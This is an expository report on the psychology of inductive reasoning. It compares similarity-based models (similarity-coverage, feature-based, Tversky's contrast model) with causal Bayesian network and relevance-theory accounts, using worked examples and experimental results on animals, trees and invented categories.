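# How people use causal models to judge the strength of inductive arguments

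## What does it mean to judge the strength of an inductive argument?

An inductive argument is one whose premises make its conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. An example is "Rabbits carry a certain bacterium, therefore foxes carry it." Most people would take the premise about rabbits as at least some reason to expect the bacterium in foxes. Since the mid-1970s, psychologists have studied how people decide how strong such a reason is. Many of their experiments use arguments about animals, partly because, as Heit explains in *Properties of inductive reasoning* (2000), people have a rich and well-documented system of categories for living things.

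A person can judge the argument about rabbits and foxes by resemblance or by cause. Rabbits and foxes are both furry, warm-blooded animals of the fields, and what is true of the insides of one is often true of the other. Foxes also eat rabbits, and a bacterium can pass from prey to predator. Both are reasons to think that foxes have the bacterium too. Hares are far more like rabbits than foxes are, but they don't eat rabbits, so someone who goes by resemblance should be surer about hares, and someone who thinks only about the food chain should be surer about foxes. The two ways of judging can also differ when the property changes. If the premise is that rabbits have a certain enzyme in the liver, foxes resemble rabbits as much as before, but a fox doesn't get the enzyme by eating a rabbit.

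The strength of an argument with premises $P$ and conclusion $C$ is how likely a person judges the conclusion to be given the premises, $\Pr(C \mid P)$, or how much the premises raise its likelihood, $\Pr(C \mid P) - \Pr(C)$. Heit, in *What Is Induction and Why Study It?*, shows why the choice matters by comparing two arguments that all mammals have hearts, one from the premise that dogs have hearts and the other from the premise that lemons have seeds. The conclusion is equally certain in both, yet the argument from dogs seems much stronger. Neither formula quite captures this difference for a reader who was already sure of the conclusion, since the conditional probability is near 1 and the rise is near 0 for both arguments.

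Researchers usually get around this problem by asking about blank properties, which are made-up or unfamiliar properties that the reasoner knows almost nothing about, such as "secretes uric acid crystals". Conclusions then start out about equally uncertain, so the two readings of strength mostly rank arguments the same way. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, give another reason for using them: people can do little reasoning about an unfamiliar property, so researchers can study how belief passes from one category to another and ignore the property itself. But blank properties also prevent people from applying most of the causal knowledge they might otherwise use.

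### How experiments measure strength

In the first influential experiment, Lance Rips (1975), whose study Heit describes, told people to imagine a small island on which every member of one species had a new contagious disease. They then estimated what proportion of each other species would have it, such as the proportion of dogs if all the rabbits were sick. The property was not completely blank, because people know that contagious diseases spread by contact and could have considered which animals on a small island meet each other.

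In other experiments, participants give ratings. Sloman and Wisniewski divided 48 students into four groups of 12 and gave each group a different set of arguments. One group rated, from 0 to 10, how likely it was that Siamese cats hate salted peanuts, and later rated the same statement again supposing that collies hate salted peanuts. The second rating measures strength as the likelihood of the conclusion given the premise. Subtracting the first rating from the second measures strength as the rise in likelihood. Most designs with a single rating measure only the likelihood given the premise.

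A third method is to ask people to choose between arguments. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, Medin, Coley and colleagues describe a question for tree experts: river birches get disease X and white oaks get disease Y, so which disease is more likely to affect all trees? Choices are easy to make, but they only rank arguments, and testing a theory that predicts exact strengths requires finer data. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers show them what one toy can do and watch what they do with a similar one. Heit notes that researchers have typically assumed that all these tasks draw on the same underlying process. This assumption is plausible for blank properties, but a later example shows that with a causal property, a conclusion can become more likely while the support for it decreases.

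### Two theories built on similarity

Three findings recur across these experiments with blank or nearly blank properties, and any theory of induction has to account for them.

People judge an argument to be stronger when its premise and conclusion categories are more alike, which is called the premise-conclusion similarity effect. Rips's participants drew stronger inferences from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears. Sloman and Wisniewski found the same tendency with familiar properties, after controlling for how likely the conclusion seemed beforehand. They also asked the students in their study to explain each statement, such as why collies would be susceptible to heat stroke. The correlation between similarity and judged likelihood was 0.40 for arguments whose statements could be explained, on average, by more than three-quarters of the students, and 0.43 for the rest. Both correlations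 are moderate, with similarity accounting for less than a fifth of the variation in judged likelihood.

A premise about a typical member of a category supports a conclusion more strongly than a premise about an atypical one, which is called the typicality effect. People drew stronger conclusions about other birds when told that bluejays had a disease than when told that geese had it. Rips statistically separated the effect of typicality from that of similarity and found that each contributed separately. The typicality of the conclusion category made no difference.

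The diversity effect is that varied premises support a general conclusion better than similar ones. For example, learning that crows and ducks have a property is better evidence that all birds have it than learning that crows and blackbirds do.

Daniel Osherson and colleagues (1990) explained all three with the similarity-coverage model. For premise categories $P_1, \dots, P_n$ and a conclusion category $C$, it gives

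$$\text{strength} = \alpha \cdot \max_i \, \text{sim}(P_i, C) \; + \; (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{coverage}(P_1, \dots, P_n; G)$$

where $G$ is the narrowest familiar category that contains all the premise categories and the conclusion category. Coverage is an average. For each member of $G$ that comes to mind, take its similarity to whichever premise category it most resembles, then average these numbers over the members. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the model's only free parameter. When the conclusion is about the whole of $G$, as in "therefore all birds have it", the similarity term becomes the same average, and strength is simply coverage.

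Suppose that a person thinking of mammals considers only rabbits, squirrels, foxes and cows. Rabbits and squirrels have a similarity of 0.8, squirrels and cows 0.3, and every other pair 0.4. Each animal's similarity to itself is 1. The conclusion is that foxes have property X, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the premise is that rabbits have X, the similarity term is 0.4. Coverage is the average of 1 (rabbits), 0.8 (squirrels), 0.4 (foxes) and 0.4 (cows), which is 0.65. Strength is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.525. The same steps give the other rows below.

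| Premise categories | Highest similarity to foxes | Coverage of mammals | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | 0.4 | 0.650 | 0.525 |
| Cows | 0.4 | 0.525 | 0.463 |
| Rabbits and squirrels | 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.550 |
| Rabbits and cows | 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Rabbits and cows are equally similar to foxes in this example, but rabbits make the better single premise because they are closer to the rest of the mammals. This is the typicality effect. Adding squirrels to rabbits helps little because rabbits already cover squirrels, while adding cows helps more because they cover mammals that rabbits cover poorly. This is the diversity effect. If the similarity between foxes and rabbits were 0.6 instead of 0.4, both terms would grow and the strength of the argument from rabbits would rise to 0.65.

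Steven Sloman's feature-based model gets similar results without any category $G$. It treats each category as a list of features, and an argument is strong to the extent that the premise categories have the features of the conclusion category. The model is a simple network in which each feature has a connection to the property X, with a weight $w_i$ that starts at 0. Each premise raises the weights of the features its category has:

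$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i + (1 - w_i)\,[1 - a_X(P)]\,f_i(P)$$

Here $f_i(P)$ is the value of feature $i$ for the premise category, and $a_X(P)$ is how strongly that category already activates X before the update. After the last premise, the strength of the argument is the activation that the conclusion category produces:

$$a_X(C) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, f_i(C)}{\sum_i f_i(C)^2}$$

With one premise and features that are simply present or absent, this is the share of the conclusion category's features that the premise category also has. The factor $1 - a_X(P)$ matters once there is another premise. Suppose the conclusion category has eight features and the first premise category has four of them, so strength is 0.5. If a second premise category also has four of the eight and shares three of them with the first, it activates X at 0.75 before it is encoded. Its one new feature therefore gets a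 weight of only 0.25, and strength rises to 0.53. If the second category instead shares one feature with the first, its three new features get 0.75 each, and strength rises to 0.78. A second premise that is similar to the first therefore adds less strength, because it brings fewer new features and the network learns less from each.

The model also explains why people often find "tigers have X, therefore buffaloes have X" stronger than the reverse. The shared features are the same in both directions, but people know more about tigers. If they know ten features of tigers and six of buffaloes, with four in common, the argument from tigers to buffaloes has strength 4/6 and the reverse has strength 4/10.

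Sloman and Wisniewski report that the model accounts for 11 of 12 known phenomena with unfamiliar properties, and that correlations between its predictions and people's ratings ranged from 0.59 to 0.97 across five data sets. The model doesn't account for the finding that an extra premise sometimes weakens an argument. Introductory psychology students preferred "flies have X, therefore bees have X" to the same argument with aardvarks added to the premises. The basic model can't produce this preference because its feature weights never fall, although Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that letting the weights decay would fix this. The similarity-coverage model can produce it because adding aardvarks widens $G$ from insects to animals, which flies and aardvarks cover poorly.

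Neither model's formula contains a term for the property, so each assigns the argument from rabbits to foxes the same strength whether the property involves a bacterium or a liver enzyme. This matters little for blank properties, but Medin and colleagues note that tree experts and the Itza' Maya, who know a great deal about local species, often reason from causes and ecology instead.

### What a causal model contains

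A causal model is a mental representation of what causes what. According to Holyoak and Cheng (2011), in *Causal Learning and Inference as a Rational Process*, it must at least include the direction of each causal link, whether the cause produces or prevents its effect, how strong the link is, and how several causes combine. A causal Bayesian network is the formal version, a graph of arrows from causes to effects with probabilities attached.

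For the bacterium, a small network has three variables, each either true or false: rabbits carry it ($R$), the local water carries it ($W$), and a given fox carries it ($F$). Foxes can catch it from either source, so the graph is

$$R \rightarrow F \leftarrow W$$

Suppose the probability that rabbits carry the bacterium is 0.25, and the probability that the water does is 0.2. Each arrow also has a causal power, which is the probability that the cause, when present, produces its effect by itself. Suppose infected rabbits infect a fox with probability 0.6 and infected water does so with probability 0.5.

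What if both are present? Adding the powers gives 1.1, which is not a possible probability. The noisy-or rule treats the causes as independent chances, each of which can produce the effect. The fox escapes only if both fail:

$$\Pr(F \mid R, W) = 1 - (1 - 0.6)(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$$

Each further cause adds another factor of the same kind. A background cause can account for sources that the graph leaves out. If unknown sources infect one fox in ten, the result becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.82. *Emergent representations of graphical structure in mechanistic neural models of causal judgment* describes this scheme, in which causes have independent chances of producing their effects, as a canonical model of human causal judgment. However, the scheme is an assumption added to the graph. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, combines causes with a logistic curve instead. Noisy-or is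 also wrong for causes that need each other, as a match needs oxygen to light.

We can now use the network to calculate the strength of the original argument, ignoring the background cause. If rabbits carry the bacterium, the water may or may not carry it too, so the probability that the fox has it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64. If rabbits don't carry it, only the water can infect the fox, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Before anyone knows about the rabbits, the probability is 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.235. The premise therefore raises the probability of the conclusion by about 0.41, to 0.64.

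If the probability of infected water rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of the conclusion given the premise rises to 0.76, because the fox now has two likely ways to catch the bacterium. But the probability of the conclusion before the premise also rises, to 0.49, so the premise adds only 0.27. Whether the argument has become stronger or weaker depends on whether the experimenter measures strength by the conclusion's probability given the premise or by how much the premise raises that probability. Nothing comparable happens in the similarity models, which don't include the water.

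Arrows also distinguish causes from signs. In Holyoak and Cheng's example, smokers' yellow fingers help to predict cancer, but wearing gloves while smoking would not prevent it. Similarly, in this graph, curing the rabbits would protect the foxes, but curing the foxes would not protect the rabbits. A table of how often the two infections occur together doesn't contain that information.

Using the graph also means assuming the Markov condition, which is that once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything except its direct and indirect effects. Rehder explains what this means for the three basic graphs.

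- **Chain.** Rabbits infect foxes, and foxes infect the ticks that feed only on them. Once it is known that the foxes carry the bacterium, news about the rabbits should not change anyone's estimate for the ticks.
- **Common cause.** A dirty pond infects both rabbits and deer. An infected rabbit is evidence about deer only because it is evidence about the pond. For someone who has already tested the pond, the argument from rabbits to deer has no strength left.
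- **Common effect.** Rabbits and water both infect foxes, as in the network above. The two causes are independent of each other, as long as nothing is known about the foxes.

The condition lets a person store only the direct links and derive the rest. A full table of probabilities for three true-or-false variables needs seven separate numbers, while the network above needed four. The condition also implies precise predictions that experimenters can test, and people's judgments often violate them.

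### Three claims about causal thinking

The claim that people reason causally about inductive arguments can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that people use causal knowledge. For example, people rate an argument about foxes and rabbits differently after being told that foxes eat rabbits. That would count against a theory in which only resemblance matters, but it wouldn't show how people used the information. They might simply give a higher rating whenever a causal story comes to mind. The relevance theory of Medin and colleagues is compatible with something like this. In that theory, people assume that a premise is informative about the conclusion and look for a link between the two, which is sometimes a causal scenario. They can do this without using a graph or probabilities.

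A stronger claim is that people compute with a causal model, so their ratings depend on the structure of the graph and the strengths of its arrows, roughly as in the calculations above. This claim is easier to disprove because it predicts a pattern across many judgments. A higher causal power should raise the rating, a common alternative cause should reduce how much the premise raises it, and a known intermediate cause should block the influence of the causes before it. People who simply gave higher ratings to arguments with a good story would not show this pattern.

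Another claim is that people simulate the mechanism, the process through which a cause brings about its effect. In *Causal Reasoning*, Lagnado (2024) defines mental simulation as running an internal model from initial conditions to possible outcomes. For the bacterium, that would mean imagining a fox catching and eating an infected rabbit, and the bacterium then surviving or dying in the fox's stomach. The number 0.6 on an arrow doesn't describe any of these steps. In *Causality in Thought*, Sloman and Lagnado (2015) accept causal Bayesian networks as the best standard for how people should reason, but consider them an incomplete account of how people do reason, partly because mechanism and simulation go beyond knowledge of probabilities.

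These claims are easy to confuse. Lagnado, for example, combines computing and simulating when summarizing an emerging view that people build internal causal models that allow them to simulate possible scenarios. But a person might picture the fox and the rabbit vividly and have no idea how probable infection is. A person can also compute without simulating, as in Rehder's theory, the mutation sampler. In this theory, a person thinks of a few states that the whole network could be in, typically starting from the state where every variable is present or the one where every variable is absent, and estimates probabilities from that small sample. The person is computing with a causal model, though with systematic errors, and never imagines bacteria moving from one animal to another.

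In this report, "model-based" inference means inference that a person computes from a representation of how the world works, not from resemblance or association alone. An inference can use causal knowledge without being model-based, as when a person simply adds to an argument's rating because a causal story seems plausible. A model-based inference can involve simulating a mechanism, but it doesn't have to, and it doesn't have to be accurate. A person who samples too few states of the right network, and so violates the Markov condition, is still reasoning from a model. Inferences are harder to classify when a simpler rule would give the same ratings as the network. In those cases, a good fit between the network's predictions and people's answers doesn't show which of the two people used, and researchers can only find out by testing arguments for which the rule and the network predict different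 ratings.

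## Which judgments does similarity fail to explain?

The similarity-coverage and feature-based models give an argument the same strength whatever property it is about. Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, tested whether the property affects people's judgments. They used animals such as whales, which are anatomically more like bears but live and move more like tuna. Participants read that one kind of animal had a property and judged the probability that another kind had it too. *Explanation and inference* reports that people generalized an anatomical property (a liver with two chambers that act as one) from bears to whales more confidently than a behavioral one (traveling in a zig-zag path). When generalizing from tuna to whales, they were more confident about the behavioral property.

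Heit describes a similar reversal with hawks. People thought hawks were more likely to have a two-chambered liver if chickens had one than if tigers did. But they thought hawks were more likely to prefer feeding at night if tigers did than if chickens did, probably because tigers and hawks both hunt. The reversal shows that people don't simply consider some properties more widespread than others. If they thought anatomical properties carried over more easily in general, they would rate them as more likely to carry over than feeding preferences for every pair of animals.

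In their third experiment, Heit and Rubinstein asked people to rate how similar the animals were in anatomy or in behavior, and used these ratings to predict inferences about each. Only anatomical similarity affected inferences about anatomy, but both kinds affected inferences about behavior. People may have reasoned that an animal's body limits what it can do, but that its habits reveal little about its internal organs, though the ratings can't confirm this.

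How people generalize also depends on the property when the items are not animals. Heit describes a study in which Charles Kalish and Susan Gelman told four-year-olds about glass scissors. The children expected metal scissors to have the same function as the glass ones, but expected a glass bottle to have the same tendency to crack in very cold water. Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy (1999) found that adults used groups such as breads to generalize biochemical properties of foods, and groups such as breakfast foods to generalize facts about how people use a food.

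No single measure of similarity can explain these results, but explaining them doesn't yet require causal reasoning. A person could use one measure to compare bodies and another to compare habits, and choose between them based on the type of property.

### Arguments that share an explanation

Steven Sloman (1994), in *When Explanations Compete*, proposed that people decide how likely a claim is partly by considering why it might be true. Heit gives two of the arguments:

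- Many ex-convicts are hired as bodyguards, therefore many war veterans are hired as bodyguards.
- Many ex-convicts are unemployed, therefore many war veterans are unemployed.

People find an argument from ex-convicts to war veterans stronger when it is about working as bodyguards than when it is about being unemployed. Overall similarity can't explain the difference, because both arguments involve the same two groups. Sloman proposes that ex-convicts and veterans become bodyguards for the same reason, which is that they are tough and experienced fighters. Unemployment probably has different causes in the two groups. An employer may reject an ex-convict because of a criminal record, which is no reason to expect veterans to be out of work.

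In another example, from Edward Smith, Eldar Shafir and Daniel Osherson (1993), people found "poodles can bite through barbed wire, therefore German shepherds can" stronger than the same argument with Dobermans in place of poodles, although Dobermans are much more like German shepherds. If even a poodle is strong enough, a German shepherd surely is. Heit points out that the diversity effect could also explain this. People may already believe that some large, fierce dog, such as a Rottweiler, can bite through the wire, and poodles add more variety to that evidence than Dobermans do. The bodyguard example is harder to explain this way, because the premises are equally varied in both arguments.

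### How experts judge the same kinds of arguments

Alejandro López and colleagues (1997) studied the Itza' Maya, who live in the rainforest of Guatemala. As Medin and colleagues describe, the Itza' reasoned about local mammals, and University of Michigan undergraduates reasoned about mammals of Michigan. Both groups drew stronger conclusions from typical animals. The students also preferred varied premises, but the Itza' did not, and on some questions they chose the less varied premises more often than chance.

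Their explanations suggest why. Told that two similar kinds of tall palm had a disease, one Itza' participant said that the shorter palms below could easily get it too. The participant was thinking about where the trees stand and how the disease would reach them. The Itza' also understood the value of varied evidence. When López and colleagues asked them how to check several bags of corn, the Itza' tended to prefer inspecting one cob from each of two bags to inspecting two cobs from one bag. Similarity still affected their judgments. They considered foxes more similar to cats than to dogs, so they thought cats were more likely than dogs to share a fox's property. The students considered foxes more similar to dogs and thought dogs were more likely to share the property.

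Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) tested American tree experts with arguments about tree diseases. No group showed a typicality effect. Taxonomists preferred varied premises, while park maintenance workers chose them less often than chance. Many experts thought about how widely people plant each tree and how easily it gets sick.

One expert's answers show that causal knowledge doesn't always come from a consistent model. On the earlier question about river birches and white oaks, the expert thought the birches' disease was more likely to affect all trees because birches are so susceptible: "if one gets it they all get it." On the next question, the expert chose the ginkgos' disease, because only a very powerful disease could infect such a resistant tree. The expert felt that these answers contradicted each other, but Medin and colleagues disagree. If diseases differ only in how powerful they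 are, only the answer about ginkgos is right, since susceptible trees also catch weak diseases. Both answers could be right if the expert also thought that sick birches would infect other trees. Otherwise, the expert was using whichever causal fact came to mind most easily.

Patrick Shafto and John Coley (2003) found that commercial fishermen also reasoned causally about disease. The fishermen used their knowledge of which sea creatures eat which, while novices relied on similarity.

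The Itza' differ from Michigan students in many ways besides their knowledge of animals. Bailenson and colleagues (2002) tested American bird experts as well as the Itza' and Northwestern students. The students showed strong typicality and diversity effects, but the bird experts and the Itza' did not reliably show either. Since the bird experts and the students came from the same country, knowledge of birds explains the difference better than culture does. But experts choose their occupations and hobbies, so these comparisons can't rule out other differences between the groups.

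A defender of the similarity models could also object that a disease isn't a blank property for someone who knows how diseases spread. Medin and colleagues reply that if researchers call a property blank only when people's answers match the models, the models become nearly untestable.

### Relevance theory and its tests

Medin and colleagues developed their relevance theory partly in response to the tree expert's answers. They borrowed from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication, in which information is more relevant the more it changes what a person believes and the less effort it takes to process. If someone reads that skunks have property X and assumes that this is informative, they think first of what is unusual about skunks, their stripes and their smell. X probably has to do with stripes if the conclusion is about zebras, and with smell if it is about onions.

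The link can also be causal. Grass and cows are not similar, but a person who reads "grass has enzyme X, therefore cows have enzyme X" will probably remember that cows eat grass and imagine the enzyme passing into the cow. Medin and colleagues suggest a test of whether the assumption of relevance causes such effects. If participants believed that the premises came from an alphabetical list, they would have less reason to look for a link, and the effects should shrink or disappear.

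In their own experiments, 30 students in the United States, 138 in Australia and 36 in Belgium rated how strong or convincing arguments were on a scale from 1 to 9. The arguments used blank properties, such as "contains retinum". The American students rated every version of each argument, while each Australian and Belgian student rated only one version. The table below shows the results for five predictions about causes. The number before each slash is the average rating of the arguments the theory predicts to be stronger, and the number after it is the average for those it predicts to be weaker.

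| Prediction | Example | United States | Australia | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from cause to effect are stronger than the reverse | Gazelles → lions vs. lions → gazelles | 4.87 / 4.48 | 4.72 / 3.68 | – |
| A causal link can outweigh similarity | Bananas → monkeys vs. mice → monkeys | 4.88 / 4.59 | 4.50 / 4.40 | – |
| A causal link between varied premises weakens the argument | Sparrows and dogs → goldfish vs. sparrows and seeds → goldfish | 3.82 / 3.56 | 5.23 / 4.61 | 3.67 / 2.72 |
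| Adding a link in the causal chain to the conclusion strengthens the argument | Grain → mice and hawks vs. grain → hawks | 4.25 / 4.15 | 4.26 / 3.58 | – |
| Adding a causally linked premise weakens the argument | Humans → oaks vs. humans and mosquitoes → oaks | 4.31 / 4.40 | 3.26 / 4.04 | 4.15 / 4.25 |

**Causal asymmetry.** In all seven pairs, students rated the argument from cause to effect as stronger than its reverse, as predicted, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The difference was much larger among the Australian students than the American ones, perhaps because the Americans saw both directions and tried to answer consistently. Students mentioned the causal link in 70% of their written reasons for arguments from cause to effect, and in 49% for the reverse. Medin and colleagues acknowledge that asking for reasons could itself have pushed people toward causal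 stories. However, the Australian students gave their reasons only after finishing all the ratings, and they showed the larger asymmetry.

The asymmetry shows that causal knowledge affects the ratings, but a causal network doesn't always predict that the argument from prey to predator is stronger. In the earlier network for rabbits and foxes, the probability that foxes carry the bacterium given that rabbits do is 0.64. The probability that rabbits carry it given that foxes do is 0.25 × 0.64 / 0.235, or about 0.68. The reverse argument is slightly stronger in this network because foxes have few other ways to catch the bacterium. According to relevance theory, the students prefer the argument from prey to predator because it takes less effort to think of a property moving up the food chain when the prey comes first.

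Twenty research assistants at the University of Leuven confirmed that the arguments set causal links against similarity. For example, 19 of them judged mice more similar to monkeys than bananas are. A similarity theory therefore predicts that mice are a much better premise, but Australian students rated the argument from bananas to monkeys at 5.19 and the one from mice to monkeys at 4.10. Across all the arguments, the causal versions were rated slightly higher, though the difference wasn't significant. An obvious causal link doesn't always outweigh a close resemblance, because in one pair the Australians rated "mosquitoes, therefore people" at 3.55 and "mosquitoes, therefore bees" at 5.23.

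**Varied premises can weaken an argument.** If sparrows and the seeds they eat both have a property, the sparrows may have got it from the seeds, so there is less reason to expect it in anything else. Arguments with less varied premises received higher average ratings in all three countries, and the overall difference was significant. The Belgian results show the largest difference, but they aren't a good test because the similarity-coverage model can predict it without any causes. Belgian students rated the argument from sparrows and dogs to goldfish at 4.24 and the one from sparrows and seeds to goldfish at 2.88. In the model, seeds widen the relevant category from animals to all living things, and a dog is more like a goldfish than a seed is.

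The Australian arguments avoid this problem because their conclusions were all about all living things. Students rated the argument from sparrows and dogs at 5.88 and the one from sparrows and seeds at 3.65. This was the only individual pair of arguments whose ratings differed significantly. With rabbits, students preferred the varied premises, rating the argument from rabbits and lettuce at 6.00 and the one from rabbits and zebras at 5.06. The evidence for this effect is therefore weaker than the averages suggest.

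**Longer causal chains.** Mice and hawks can't both have a property unless hawks have it, so adding mice to the conclusion should never make an argument stronger. Yet Australian students rated the argument from grain to mice and hawks at 5.06, compared with 3.66 for mice alone and 3.80 for hawks alone. American students' ratings showed the same pattern with owls in place of hawks. Mentioning mice apparently helped people see how something in grain could reach a bird of prey. In most of the other examples, though, the rating for the double conclusion fell between the ratings for its two parts, which would also happen if people averaged the two.

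The last prediction in the table failed. Adding a causally linked premise raised the average rating in every country. Only 20% of the reasons people gave for these arguments mentioned the causal link, so Medin and colleagues suspect that the links weren't obvious enough.

### Can similarity shift with context?

A defender of similarity can reply that these results count only against a fixed measure of similarity. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that the features people use to judge similarity can depend on context. If so, a question about livers might make people compare anatomy, and a question about movement might make them compare behavior.

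This reply works well for Heit and Rubinstein's results. It is also testable, because their third experiment measured anatomical and behavioral similarity directly instead of inferring them from the strength ratings. The reply also works for the foods and the glass scissors, as long as researchers can measure each kind of similarity separately.

It can also explain other results from Medin and colleagues, in which the premises share a striking feature that the conclusion category lacks. Belgian students rated the argument from penguins and frogs to giraffes 3.89, but the argument from penguins and polar bears to giraffes only 2.83. Penguins and polar bears both live in the cold, so people may suspect that the property has to do with cold. Going by biological category alone, the second argument should be at least as strong as the first, since polar bears and giraffes are both mammals. Similarly,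 American students rated the argument from brown bears to buffalo 5.57, but only 4.83 when the premises also included polar bears and grizzly bears. Medin and colleagues accept that a similarity model could explain such results if it gave more weight to the features that all the premises share.

Shifting weights may not be needed to explain some of these results. When the Leuven research assistants compared the premises, 18 of 20 judged bats more similar to robins than to elephants, although bats and elephants are both mammals. Medin and colleagues dropped that item from their analysis. Heit and Feeney, in *Relations between premise similarity and inductive strength*, retested arguments from the study and found the same pattern of strength ratings, but their participants' similarity judgments suggested that the premises meant to be more varied were actually more similar. If so, people were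 following the diversity effect, and the researchers had misjudged which premises were more varied.

The reply is less convincing for bodyguards. A similarity theorist can say that a question about bodyguards makes people compare toughness, and that ex-convicts and veterans are alike in that respect. But the theorist still has to explain why people compare toughness, and what they should compare when the question is about unemployment. The natural way to choose the right features is to know why people hire bodyguards and why people lose their jobs. Heit similarly points out that saying a property makes some features more important doesn't explain how people pick those features. He thinks they probably rely on memory of past inferences and on reasoning about explanations.

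Judgments about bananas and monkeys are even harder to explain by similarity. Both might be found in a tropical forest, but it is hard to see which other features would make a banana more like a monkey than a mouse is. Counting "monkeys eat bananas" as a kind of similarity adds the causal relation under another name.

### Why the direction of an argument matters

Shifting the context doesn't help a symmetric measure of similarity to explain causal asymmetry. If gazelles are as similar to lions as lions are to gazelles, changing which features count changes both similarities by the same amount. In the similarity-coverage model, the similarity terms of the two arguments cancel, and the only difference left is

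$$\text{strength}(\text{gazelles} \to \text{lions}) - \text{strength}(\text{lions} \to \text{gazelles}) = (1-\alpha)\,[\text{coverage}(\text{gazelles}) - \text{coverage}(\text{lions})]$$

where both coverages are of the same category, such as mammals. The model can therefore produce an asymmetry, but only if one animal represents the category better than the other. This is how it explains why people find an argument from robins to geese stronger than the reverse. To explain the students' ratings in the same way, gazelles would have to be more typical mammals than lions, and beetles more typical animals than crows. Medin and colleagues didn't collect typicality ratings for these pairs, so they can't exclude this completely. But it would be a strange coincidence if the food were always more typical than whatever eats it.

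The feature-based model predicts that arguments from the better-known category are stronger, as with tigers and buffaloes. Most students probably know more about lions than about gazelles, so the argument from lions should be stronger, but they said the argument from gazelles was.

A further reply is to make similarity itself asymmetric. Amos Tversky (1977) proposed that people judge similarity by weighing shared features against the features that belong to only one of the two things. For a premise category $P$ and a conclusion category $C$, his contrast model can be written as

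$$s(P,C) = t\,f(P \cap C) - a\,f(P \setminus C) - b\,f(C \setminus P)$$

where $f$ measures how important a set of features is, $P \cap C$ contains the features they share, and $P \setminus C$ contains those that only the premise category has. If $a$ and $b$ differ, similarity depends on the direction of the comparison. Heit, in *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction*, applied this model to a range of findings about induction, including asymmetries and the effects of different properties.

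Suppose again that people know ten features of tigers and six of buffaloes, with four in common, and that every feature counts equally. With $t = 1$, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the similarity from tigers to buffaloes is 4 − 0.2 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.8, and the reverse is 4 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = 0.6. These weights correctly predict that the argument from tigers is stronger. But if the feature counts are the same for lions and gazelles, the weights also predict that the argument from lions is stronger, although the students preferred the one from gazelles. Making $a$ larger than $b$ would correct the prediction for gazelles but reverse the one for tigers, so no fixed pair of weights predicts both preferences.

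The weights could instead vary with the property and the pair of animals. A person could then favor the argument from gazelles to lions when the property is carrying a bacterium but not when it is having a gene. But similarity doesn't determine when the weights should change. To choose them correctly, the person would need to know that lions eat gazelles and that eating an animal can pass on its bacteria but not its genes.

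## How does the cause of a property affect its generalization?

Someone who knows why one animal has a property can often work out which others should have it without comparing the animals overall. Rehder (2007), in *Property Generalization as Causal Reasoning*, gives the example of meeting someone from Uzbekistan for the first time who has bad breath. Someone who knew nothing about the country would probably not conclude that bad breath is common there. That conclusion would be more reasonable if they knew that the cause was garlic and that most people in the country eat a lot of it, and less reasonable if the cause was a rotten tooth. The person is equally similar to other Uzbeks in both cases, but eating a lot of garlic is more common among them than having a rotten tooth.

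Relevance theory can predict which of two arguments people will prefer, but not how likely they will judge a conclusion to be. Rehder's theory predicts this judgment, at least for explained properties, which are new properties whose cause the reasoner knows.

### An equation for explained properties

Rehder (2009), in *Causal-Based Property Generalization*, calls this kind of inference causal-based. If $C$ is the cause and $N$ is the new property, the proportion of a category's members that have the new property is

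$$P(N) = m\,P(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is the proportion that have the cause and $m$ is the reliability of the mechanism, or its causal power. Suppose that 75% of the ants in a species have blood high in iron sulfate, and that such blood gives an ant stinging venom with probability 0.8. Of 100 ants, 75 have the blood and 60 of those have the venom, so $P(N)$ = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60.

Some ants may also get stinging venom in another way. If a background cause produces it with probability $b$, the noisy-or rule gives

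$$P(N) = m\,P(C) + b - m\,b\,P(C)$$

Subtracting the last term avoids double-counting the ants in which both causes work. With $b$ = 0.1, the result is 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.06 = 0.64. Of the 100 ants, 60 get the venom from iron sulfate, and 4 of the other 40 get it from something else.

The same reasoning applies when the conclusion is about one particular ant. If that ant has the iron sulfate, the probability that it has the venom is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. If it doesn't, only the background cause can produce the venom, and the probability is 0.1.

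None of these formulas includes similarity. Once a person knows how common and how reliable the cause is, it shouldn't matter whether the ant with the venom is typical, or whether two ants with venom are alike. This is a strong prediction because it assumes that people take both numbers as given. A reasonable person who was unsure about $m$ could learn something about it from each new ant.

### Do explanations replace similarity?

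In 2006, Rehder reported five experiments with invented categories, including Kehoe Ants, Lake Victoria Shrimp and a car called the Romanian Rogo. Students first learned four or five characteristic features of a category. In the first three experiments, they learned that each feature occurred in 75% of members. They had to pass a test on this information without a mistake before continuing.

The students then saw a category member with a new property. In most of the experiments, they moved a slider between "None" and "All" to estimate what proportion of the category had the property, which gave a rating from 0 to 100. Some of the new properties were blank, while others came with a sentence saying which feature caused them. Here are some of the properties for Kehoe Ants:

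| Feature | Explained property | Blank property |
|---|---|---|
| Blood high in iron sulfate | Stinging venom, because the venom contains iron sulfate | Parasites on the eyes |
| Hyperactive immune system | High body temperature, because the immune system raises it | Attacks a poisonous insect |
| Thick blood | Can't move in cold weather, because of the thick blood | Shell coated with calcium |

The studies of experts compared different groups of people, whereas all of Rehder's students learned both kinds of property. Rehder counterbalanced which category had the explanations.

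**Typicality.** In the first experiment, 30 University of Colorado students saw ants with one to four of the characteristic features. Every ant had the feature that was supposed to cause the explained property. As expected, students generalized blank properties more strongly from typical ants. Typicality had a weaker but still significant effect for explained properties.

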